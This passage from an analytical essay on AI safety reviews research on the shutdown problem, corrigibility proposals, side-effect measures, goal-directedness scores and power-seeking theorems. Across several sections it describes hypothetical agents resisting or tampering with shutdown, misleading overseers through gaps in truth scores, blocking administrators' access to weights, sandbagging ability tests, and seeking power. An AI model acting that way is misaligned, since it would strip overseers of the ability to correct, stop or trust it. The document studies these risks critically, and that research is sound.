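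Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* sets three aims for this line of research: the AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent its use, and should not want to cause its use. The 2015 formula does not achieve the first aim at all, and the coin example shows that it does not fully achieve the other two.

### A conflict in the list itself

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixed by changing how the agent reasons about the effects of its actions, since it behaves as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. If so, the example is evidence against one formula but not against the list of requirements.

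The building site is more serious because the problem follows from the list without any formula. Suppose one plan is worth 10 by U_N and produces machines that ignore shutdown commands, while another is worth 9.9 and produces machines that obey them. If "otherwise maximise U_N" means that the agent acts exactly as a maximiser of U_N would until somebody presses the button, it must choose the plan worth 10. But it must choose the other plan to meet the requirement on successors, and no utility function can make it do both.

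The discovery that doing a job and staying correctable can exclude each other could hardly have come from the informal concept of corrigibility. Most people would agree that a good assistant does both, and nothing in the word "corrigible" suggests that the two can conflict.

But the proof depends on the word "otherwise". The last requirement could also mean that the agent should maximise U_N among the plans that meet the other four. The agent then accepts 9.9 and the contradiction disappears. The list still doesn't specify how much the agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues raise this question and reject the answer "however much it takes", since an agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

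According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximisation and do not depend on anything unique to shutdown. This suggests that another possible response is to keep the requirements and change the assumptions about the agent.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works out which assumptions cause the trouble. He requires the agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. This list keeps the first three requirements from 2015, weakens maximisation to competence, and drops the separate requirement on successors. The conflict on the building site can't arise under these requirements, but Thornley finds a different one, between leaving the button alone and being useful.

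He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. His First Theorem gives six conditions under which an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Most of the conditions look like minimal good sense. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, have transitive preferences, and prefer a higher chance of the outcome it likes better. It must also care about tampering only for its results.

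The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent discovers facts for us, and its run can be short or long and can yield anything from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 2 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a short run with 3 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, at most 6 can be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to tamper with the button.

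Tampering takes time and effort, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it also doesn't care about an extra step in which it finds nothing, it prefers finding 0 facts and then 101 to finding 50 and then having to shut down. It would therefore give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent with no patience at all would not make this trade, but it would be of little use.

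Thornley uses the theorems to guide design. An agent guaranteed not to tamper with the shutdown button must violate at least one of the conditions, so he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate each one, and whether doing so would prevent tampering. In what he calls a cursory examination, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. He could not have done this with the 2015 list, because it describes only what the agent should do, while his conditions also describe how it forms preferences.

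He went on to explore completeness, the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People seem to violate it. Someone who can't decide between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her choose law. An agent that compared short and long runs in this way could care about facts without caring how long it runs.

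### The cost of not caring about length

A team that includes Thornley and Carissa Cullen has since trained agents along these lines. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the method and criticises it. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can make the game longer by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The training aims at agents that have preferences only between games of the same length and otherwise choose the length at random. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the game's length, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely. They also measure usefulness:

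Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in games of length l) / (most coins one could expect at length l).

The trained agents come close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. A neutral agent that plays each length half the time and collects every coin it can gets a perfect usefulness score of 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 100/100 = 1. But it collects only 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always chose the long game would get 100. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from the ordinary notion, and Thorstad suggests reading their method as a compromise on competence.

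The loss of coins is hard to avoid, because an agent that delays shutdown to collect more of them is doing what the ban on preventing shutdown was meant to rule out. To let the agent collect those coins, someone would have to specify which delays are allowed.

Thorstad prefers to change the list of requirements. He is interested in arguments that AI threatens human survival, so he requires obedience only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He replaces the shutdown button with a request to shut down. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since it might be good for an agent on course for a catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

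Thorstad then denies that Thornley's theorems show this narrower problem to be hard. He mainly objects to the condition that the agent is indifferent to tampering as such. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once people ask it to. The request is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous.

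Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that the dislike would be general or strong enough. An agent that learns not to block the shutdown button may still use misleading arguments to discourage people from pressing it, or build a decoy. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

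That is a fair point about what the theorems prove, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who wants the shutdown button for cases in which training has failed to make the agent care about the right things. Soares and colleagues describe a system that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The system might learn from people which drugs satisfy them most, but it would still resist being turned off, because a shutdown would end the drugging.

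### A proposal that keeps all five requirements

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to all five requirements from the 2015 list and claims the first implementable framework that provably meets them. He first shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which shutting down earns nothing, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and the agent can change its own reward to a higher value.

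His alternative gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding changes that are hard to reverse, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart to protect the priorities. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10. The weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a single round. The deference score is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down, so waiting gains 2 × 43 = 86. The scores for truth, reversibility and the task can together change the sum by at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 2 × 10 = 85. The agent therefore always waits if the switch is equally accessible either way.

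Nayebi ranks the task last, so no amount of task reward within the assumed bounds can justify breaching the other requirements. This settles how much reward would justify a breach, which the 2015 list left open. He also defines creating a new program so that the program inherits all five scores, which means his agent never has the option of building disobedient machines. Utility indifference failed because an agent had that option and could gain slightly by taking it.

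His results about repeated rounds use a discount factor γ, the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. The margin for reversibility can't exceed its own weight w, and M is more than 4w because it includes three larger weights. So w must be greater than 8wγ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. This bound is not in the paper, but it follows from the stated conditions for any choice of weights. The guarantee therefore covers only extremely impatient agents, which Thornley expected to be safer but less useful.

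The scores can also miss what the designer meant. Nayebi's truth score checks whether each sentence is true, so the agent could tell its overseer that the switch worked this morning and leave out that it has since noticed the switch fail. The agent can have a reason to mislead, because its task score depends on which plans people approve. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that penalties for deception merely encourage an agent to look for ways of misleading people that the definition doesn't cover. Nayebi accepts that developers would have to learn accurate scores from data, and calls this the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. On the 2015 view, that problem contains much of the original difficulty.

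He also proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever break the requirements. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program eventually halts, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps remains feasible, and the result doesn't prevent a developer from verifying a particular program that she designed to be verified.

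The approaches of Thornley and Nayebi may be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences. The incomplete preferences in its title are Thornley's proposed solution. Non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing a greater one, are a strict version of Nayebi's priorities.

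### Measuring side effects

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage that a system with the wrong goal can do, by subtracting from its reward a measure of how much it changes the world. In 2018 Alexander Turner published a list of 16 properties that such a measure should have. For example, it should penalise irreversible changes more heavily, work in any environment, and not reward a system for saving a vase and then breaking it to restore the expected outcome. It should also not depend on human values, because it is a safeguard for when developers fail to specify those values correctly.

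Rohin Shah pointed out that a constant penalty for doing anything would meet every item except the demand for a natural concept, which is a matter of judgement. Turner had not required that the system be able to do anything useful. Shah expected this extra requirement to create a conflict, since a measure can hardly be objective, prevent every catastrophe and still permit useful work. He argued that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe if people had cared above all about remaining the best Go players, and that a measure that ignores values can't take into account that they don't. Turner replied that real catastrophes destroy our ability to pursue many different goals, while people could still switch off a program that beat them. Shah later agreed that his example was a bit extreme, but kept the general claim. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed measures of this kind, said on the podcast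 AXRP (2021) that a measure independent of values is probably impossible if it must also be useful.

The evidence for this conflict is weaker than for the one about successors. Shah said that he had not proved it, and "objective", "safe" and "useful" have no agreed formal definitions from which to derive a contradiction. Turner could reasonably answer that failing to see a solution doesn't show that none exists. He later stopped using his list as a guide, although he thought Shah's three requirements were about right. He started again from the intended use, in which people give a system a goal, watch what it does and correct the goal when it is wrong. In the meantime, the system must not make the outcome people want impossible or harder to reach.

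## When a definition meets its requirements and still may not help

A definition can meet all its requirements and still not help the people who wanted it decide anything. Jenner's smallest abstraction, which turned out to be just the program's answer, was a small example. Two larger ones come from work on systems that pursue goals. One group of researchers wanted a tool for measuring goal-directedness, another wanted a theorem about power, and both got what they wanted.

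### A score for pursuing a goal

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much assuming a goal helps us predict a system's behaviour. They compare a prediction that assumes the system chooses at random with one that assumes it pursues a utility function U with some degree of competence.

The second prediction has to allow for systems that pursue a goal badly. For each level of expected utility that one can reach in the task, MacDermott and his co-authors therefore take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. If the task has a single decision, these policies all have the form

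π_β(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action takes almost all the probability. In longer tasks, a value that takes later steps into account replaces U(a).

The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ].

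The sum runs over the system's decisions. In each one, s is the situation, a is the action the system takes and n is the number of actions it could have taken. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction then gives the cheese side a probability of 90%. Averaged over the mouse's choices, the logarithm of this prediction is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47. For the random prediction, which gives each side 50%, it is log₂ ½ = −1. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0. In the paper's example, the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits.

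The score also measures evidence. After ten separate choices, the mouse that is right 90% of the time scores 5.3 bits in total, or odds of about 40 to 1 that it is pursuing cheese rather than choosing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has three properties they wanted:

- It stays the same if we add a constant to U or multiply U by any number except zero.
- It is 0 for a policy that chooses at random. The maximum is the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one.
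- It is 0 if the system's decisions can't affect U.

The first property rules out the defect that Wentworth found in Shimi's explainability formula. It also improves on an established method for inferring goals from behaviour, in which doubling U makes the same mouse look more goal-directed even though its preferences haven't changed.

MacDermott and colleagues also deal with the definition that admitted rocks, but only by requiring the user to choose variables, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese, that exclude the system's own actions. If U may depend on those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason as before. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore reveal little.

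These requirements mostly concern how a measurement should behave. None of them is among Shimi's four constraints, which tied goal-directedness to uses such as explaining convergent subgoals. One theorem in the paper comes closer to such a use. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome, provided that U can be any function of the variable being scored. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an evaluator can find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the outcome.

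### Results on a windy cliff

The experiments used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between the two corners. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

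MacDermott and colleagues computed two scores for each policy, one using the true reward as U and the other using the utility function over positions that best predicted the behaviour. They trained a small neural network to find that function. An evaluator would need the second score for a system whose goals are unknown.

In one experiment, they gave the agent an optimal policy but enlarged the goal region:

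| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper says the score for the true reward falls as the task becomes easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. But in the last row, that score rises from 16.8 to 18.9. The other score stays high because an optimal agent goes to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that values only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

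With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scores 34.3, but the true reward scores 37.8. A complete search over a class that includes the true reward would have found a score of at least 37.8. MacDermott and his co-authors acknowledge that their search gives only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the search failed rather than that the system lacks a goal.

The other experiment tested policies that make random moves part of the time. As expected, both scores fell as the share of random moves grew. But with 10% random moves, the score for the true reward was already only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy in the table. The score with a searched-for utility function fell much less, to 26.1. A likely explanation is that in the model of an imperfect agent, serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, while these policies make both equally often. An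 evaluator who knew the agent's real goal would see the score drop by more than 90%, even though the agent still makes the best move at least 90% of the time.

The stated limits matter more in practice than these small numbers. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, so records of a system's past behaviour are not enough. The computation may be intractable for large problems. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get arbitrarily different scores, because that move may take them into different parts of the environment.

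A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they offer a version with a minus sign as an alternative. The reasons for the score support both versions about equally well, so the choice between them depends on what the score is used for. Someone looking for signs of deliberate behaviour wants the version without the minus sign, while someone checking whether an assistant serves its user wants the version with it.

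Long tasks make comparisons harder. A mouse that chooses correctly 60% of the time scores only 0.03 bits per choice, but after 100 choices it has 2.9 bits, almost three times the score of a mouse that made one perfect choice. The larger number correctly measures the evidence, but it would be a poor reason to call the first mouse more determined.

### A second measure with the same name

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Tom Everitt had also worked on the earlier score, which the new paper lists among those that mix up goal-directedness with performance. The new measure is

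(actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result).

The two definitions disagree about simple cases. Suppose one mouse has a perfect sense of smell but goes to the cheese only 90% of the time. Another always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 90% of the time. They behave alike, so both get 0.53 bits on the earlier score. If finding cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, both average 0.8, while random choice averages 0. The first mouse could have averaged 1, so it gets 0.8 on the new score. The second did as well as its sense of smell allowed, so it gets 1.

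Applying this to language models requires knowing what each model can do. Everitt and colleagues built tasks out of smaller tasks and tested the smaller ones separately. All the tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%.

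For the separate test, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of its towers is the best result the model is capable of. Suppose this is 17 cm, random towers average 15 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm. The model scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measured less accurately, and so could manage only 16 cm at best, would score 1 for towers of the same height.

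The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers while some actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages interrupted the work, and to do all this without knowing the heights beforehand. Everitt and his co-authors tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

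Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, it was unclear whether they fell short at all. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured each block a single time, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a worse tower anyway. Longer prompts did not explain the drop in measurements. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out a given plan almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan.

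The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and most ranked similarly on their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept collapsing. When Everitt and his co-authors told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell far short of its abilities. The consistent order suggests that the score reflects something about a model beyond one particular task, though all the tasks involved the same toy blocks.

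Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers could try to raise the score to get more autonomous agents, or monitor it as a warning sign, because agents with strong goals may use unsafe means. For monitoring, correcting for ability may be a mistake, because a strong model that uses half its abilities could do more harm than a weak one that uses all of them. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, as the paper acknowledges, while many of the feared dangers come from goals that nobody gave the system. It also depends on the model doing its best in the separate tests of its abilities. A model that held back equally in all tests would seem weaker than it is and could still score close to 1.

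### Whether such a score can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue, partly from odd examples, that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wanders randomly is as likely to get cheese as any other mouse. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good for reaching the black hole. They worry that a behavioural definition would then count every mouse as pursuing cheese or black holes.

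The formula handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. When all policies have the same expected utility, it allows only the random prediction, so every mouse scores 0. They correctly note that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all mice equally goal-directed. This is the right result for a measure of evidence, because no behaviour in such a grid could give us any evidence about what the mouse wants.

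Their objection about the description of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general or something yellow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Each description is a different utility function, and many of them predict the observed behaviour equally well. In the cliff experiment, for example, the agent's reward covered up to four squares, but a goal of reaching only the nearest ones predicted its path better.

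Another problem is that the score treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, even when that includes other agents. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and each watches the other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the second mouse's best move depends on which. Methods from game theory can handle this mutual influence, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

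Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that its traces in the weights are unrecognisable. This is weak evidence against probing in general, because researchers usually read a network's activity while it works on a known input, which is much easier to interpret than its weights alone.

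Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and cited the critique as one reason for looking beyond behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. But when there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

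They then trained a second network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The second network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, though blurred over several squares. Arghal and his co-authors used these maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it seemed to represent the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to the model's poor internal maps rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

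That conclusion needs some caution. An open grid often has two optimal moves out of four, so a blurred map will make some mistakes look optimal by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid better than they fitted the reconstructed maps, although the fit to the maps improved when the analysis allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. Altering the model's activity at a single layer didn't change its choices, and the experimenters say that establishing a causal link remains an open challenge.

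This work gives one interpretation of the model more support, but researchers still have to choose an interpretation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a disadvantage to AI systems with goals, accepts this. It answers the worry that attributing a goal is only an interpretation by noting that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this reply, since they don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided. They mainly ask that researchers state the assumptions and apply the methods only where those assumptions hold.

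Stating what the definition is for helps here. One of their examples is a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. A company that fears this can set U to 1 if access is blocked and 0 otherwise, and measure how well this goal predicts the model's behaviour. The company can ignore whether the model "really" wants to block access or only wants to finish a task uninterrupted, unless the two would lead to different behaviour that the company cares about. The score still depends on which goal is chosen, but the company has a reason for its choice.

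### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined power for use in a theorem. They wanted to settle a dispute about whether intelligent agents would seek resources and power whatever their goals, so they needed a definition that doesn't presuppose any particular goal.

They take power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let V*_R(s, γ) be the total reward that the best policy for R can get from state s, where each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. Then

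POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over D. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest to an average per step.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in room A or room B. Each of the three final states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run. Once it is off, its average reward is 1/2. If it stays on, it can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. Staying on therefore leads to more POWER.

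Staying on is also optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. Each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach two of them only by staying on.

Leading to a state with more POWER and being more likely to be optimal are different properties of a move. If they were the same, the theorem would be true by definition. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a case where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second move is more likely to be optimal. The theorem therefore has to identify environments in which moves to states with more POWER are also more likely to be optimal.

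An early version required the rewards of different states to be independent and have the same distribution. The published theorem relies on symmetries of the environment instead. In the example, we can match being off with room A and still have room B left over. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 0.5 and 0, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so the optimal agent stays on in most cases. This count doesn't require a distribution over goals.

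The remaining assumptions are strong. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and its policy is optimal. Counting rearrangements also doesn't measure how likely each one is. If a developer deliberately gives the highest reward to being off, it doesn't matter that four of the other arrangements would have been dangerous.

The definition met its requirements. It fits ordinary judgements about money and freedom of action well enough, it makes sense in every state of the model, and it led to a theorem that is neither trivial nor obvious.

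### What the theorem shows about trained systems

Richard Ngo, who had also proposed the list of traits for goal-directedness, thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. In an online exchange with Turner, he argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the computer game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

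Turner compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, a simple case to which one then adds the details that matter. He also argued that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that staying on is better for most goals. We can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game.

Ngo replied that some simplifications replace the thing being studied with something different. He said an optimal policy that lists the best action for every state is more like a cheat sheet than like skill, and that the two look similar only in very simple cases. He also said that the goals a network learns in training may be quite unlike reward functions. If training tends to produce systems that follow rules and rarely plan towards outcomes, most reward functions could produce systems that don't seek power,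 even if the optimal policies for those functions do.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) observed that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing what a decision procedure is aimed at can redirect it to different outcomes. In the example with two rooms, an agent that always picks the second-best final state is retargetable. Over the six arrangements of rewards, the second-best state is "off" in two cases and a room in four, so this agent also usually stays on, as does an agent that always picks the worst state. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that switches itself off whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

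This answers Ngo's first objection much better than the second. The argument still relies on counting the possible targets as if any of them could turn up, while a developer tries to train for particular ones. Turner himself has called it unrealistic to assume that the goals people might specify include every rearrangement. The count would be most informative if training missed its aim without favouring any outcome. But that is a claim about training, so nobody can establish it from the theorem.

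The result also depends on how the states are described. A critic of the theorems pointed out that we can add a log of all past actions to each state without changing what the agent can do. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. If the model allows the same number of actions in every state, even after a shutdown, and rewards are random and independent, all states have equal POWER. Turner shared the intuition that random goals about entire histories might not favour power, and expected the effect mainly for goals with a simpler structure. The score of goal-directedness has a similar problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal may depend on actions. In both cases the mathematics is correct whether or not actions are included, so the reason for excluding them has to come from outside the mathematics.

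Thorstad (2024) later argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. By then Turner had criticised his own work, writing that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. Turner still found the theorems interesting as statements about an agent that plans with an internal utility function, but not as statements about optimal policies for a reward function.

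Turner also added a warning to his online explanation of the theorems. The explanation treats a reward function as specifying the agent's goal, and he now calls this a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of AI. He thinks the first paper makes the same mistake very strongly and the second less so. He now sees reward in training as more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. A system rewarded for collecting coins may have learned to want coins, to move right, or to do something else that coincided with the reward.

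He still considers the first paper well written within its scope, but thinks its value is modest. He wrote that research on power-seeking is better than nothing, but that he found it hard to imagine anyone saying later that alignment would have failed without it.

### From a definition to a decision

A definition supports a theorem or a measurement, which supports a claim about a real system, which in turn supports a decision. The definition of POWER met the requirements of the theorem, but applying the theorem to trained networks required another argument. Turner's second thoughts concern that later step rather than an error in the definition or in a proof.

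The cryptographers' definition of secrecy was much closer to its practical use than POWER is. Goldwasser and Micali's proof was about the same scheme that card players would use, whereas the theorems about POWER concern an optimal or retargetable agent, and a developer has to decide about a particular network.

Measurement has similar gaps. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an agent work on its servers without supervision. It computes the agent's maximum entropy score in a test environment and gets 30. To use this score, the company would need to know whether agents that score high in the test also pursue goals on the servers, whether such agents are more likely to do damage, and what score is too high. MacDermott and colleagues hope their measure will help companies and regulators track how goal-directed AI systems are, but they don't propose a score at which anyone should act.

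The list of requirements would have been longer if it had started from the decision. The company needs a score that doesn't change much when the agent moves from the test to the servers, and the example of two almost identical policies shows that the maximum entropy score doesn't meet this requirement. Invariance to the scale of U isn't enough, though it is still necessary because a company can hardly rely on a number that depends on arbitrary units.

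*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They took these ideas from American case law and philosophical texts about intent, and the levels in each rating serve as thresholds for managing risk. On the purpose scale, a system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and one at level 2 keeps a goal within a single context.

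A threshold of this kind makes the decision explicit, but it doesn't establish that systems above it are more dangerous. In the test, one criterion for purpose is resistance to hostile attempts to redirect the system. A bank would want this in an assistant that criminals try to manipulate, but it would be alarming if the assistant also resisted the bank's own staff. The assistant might be rated at the same level in both cases, so a regulator would need a further test of whose instructions it resists.

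Researchers can't always begin with the decision. When Turner started, nobody could say precisely what goals a trained network has, but he could prove a theorem about optimal agents. Even then, he could have written down the next step as a separate claim, for example that trained agents choose among outcomes in the way the theorem assumes, and looked early for evidence against it. Ngo's objections were about exactly this claim.

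Researchers could do something similar for the scores. They could train a few dozen agents with different goals, compute both the maximum entropy score and the score corrected for ability in one environment, and then check which agents avoid being switched off in another. If only one score predicted this, a company would have a reason to prefer that score. If neither did, the company would know that both definitions still lack a link to this decision, even if researchers had proved that both have many desirable properties.

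## Whether naming the use removes the vagueness or moves it

Tying a definition to a use helps only if the use is clearer than the concept. A researcher may want a definition of goal-directedness so that she can check the arguments about AI risk, but if those arguments are vague about goals, she can't learn much from them about what the definition should be. Shimi made this complaint before he began to recommend working from uses.

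### Shimi's case against working backwards

Early in 2021, Shimi tried the backward approach and gave it up. He started with *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Stephen Omohundro argues for convergent subgoals, and asked what the argument needs from goal-directedness. For the subgoal of self-improvement, he found it needs only that a goal-directed system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. For the subgoal of becoming more rational, it needs the system to try to get better at accomplishing its goals. He reached the same answer for the remaining subgoals and for every other argument about AI risk that he knew to rely on goal-directedness.

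Shimi had hoped to learn what "goal-directed" has to mean, but he arrived at the idea that the system is trying to achieve something, which was the idea he had wanted to make precise. He concluded that the arguments "depend completely on the intuitions themselves", and *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* repeats the passage. In that case, a researcher may as well take the forward approach.

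Richard Ngo replied that working from intuitions is hardly distinct from working backwards, because anyone who works from intuitions has to choose which ones to use. Intuitions about people alone would miss a lot of what matters in AI, while intuitions about superintelligent machines are already close to the arguments about risk. Ngo agreed that working backwards would fail if the aim was to find one fundamental property, but he thought this was a bad aim. He expected agency to be a loose cluster of traits, like the concepts of a table or democracy, which nobody has formally defined. He recommended asking which traits are most useful to include and how they interact, and then asking the same questions about each trait.

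Ngo described his own work as a backward approach in four steps. It starts from the claim that people could build AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency. Such systems probably share some habits of thought, such as making long-term plans. Researchers can look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's abilities, and design training that prevents them. The first step is still somewhat vague because it relies on the word "intuitively". But the later steps give researchers a reason to keep or drop a trait, because they can try to measure how removing it affects a system's safety and performance.

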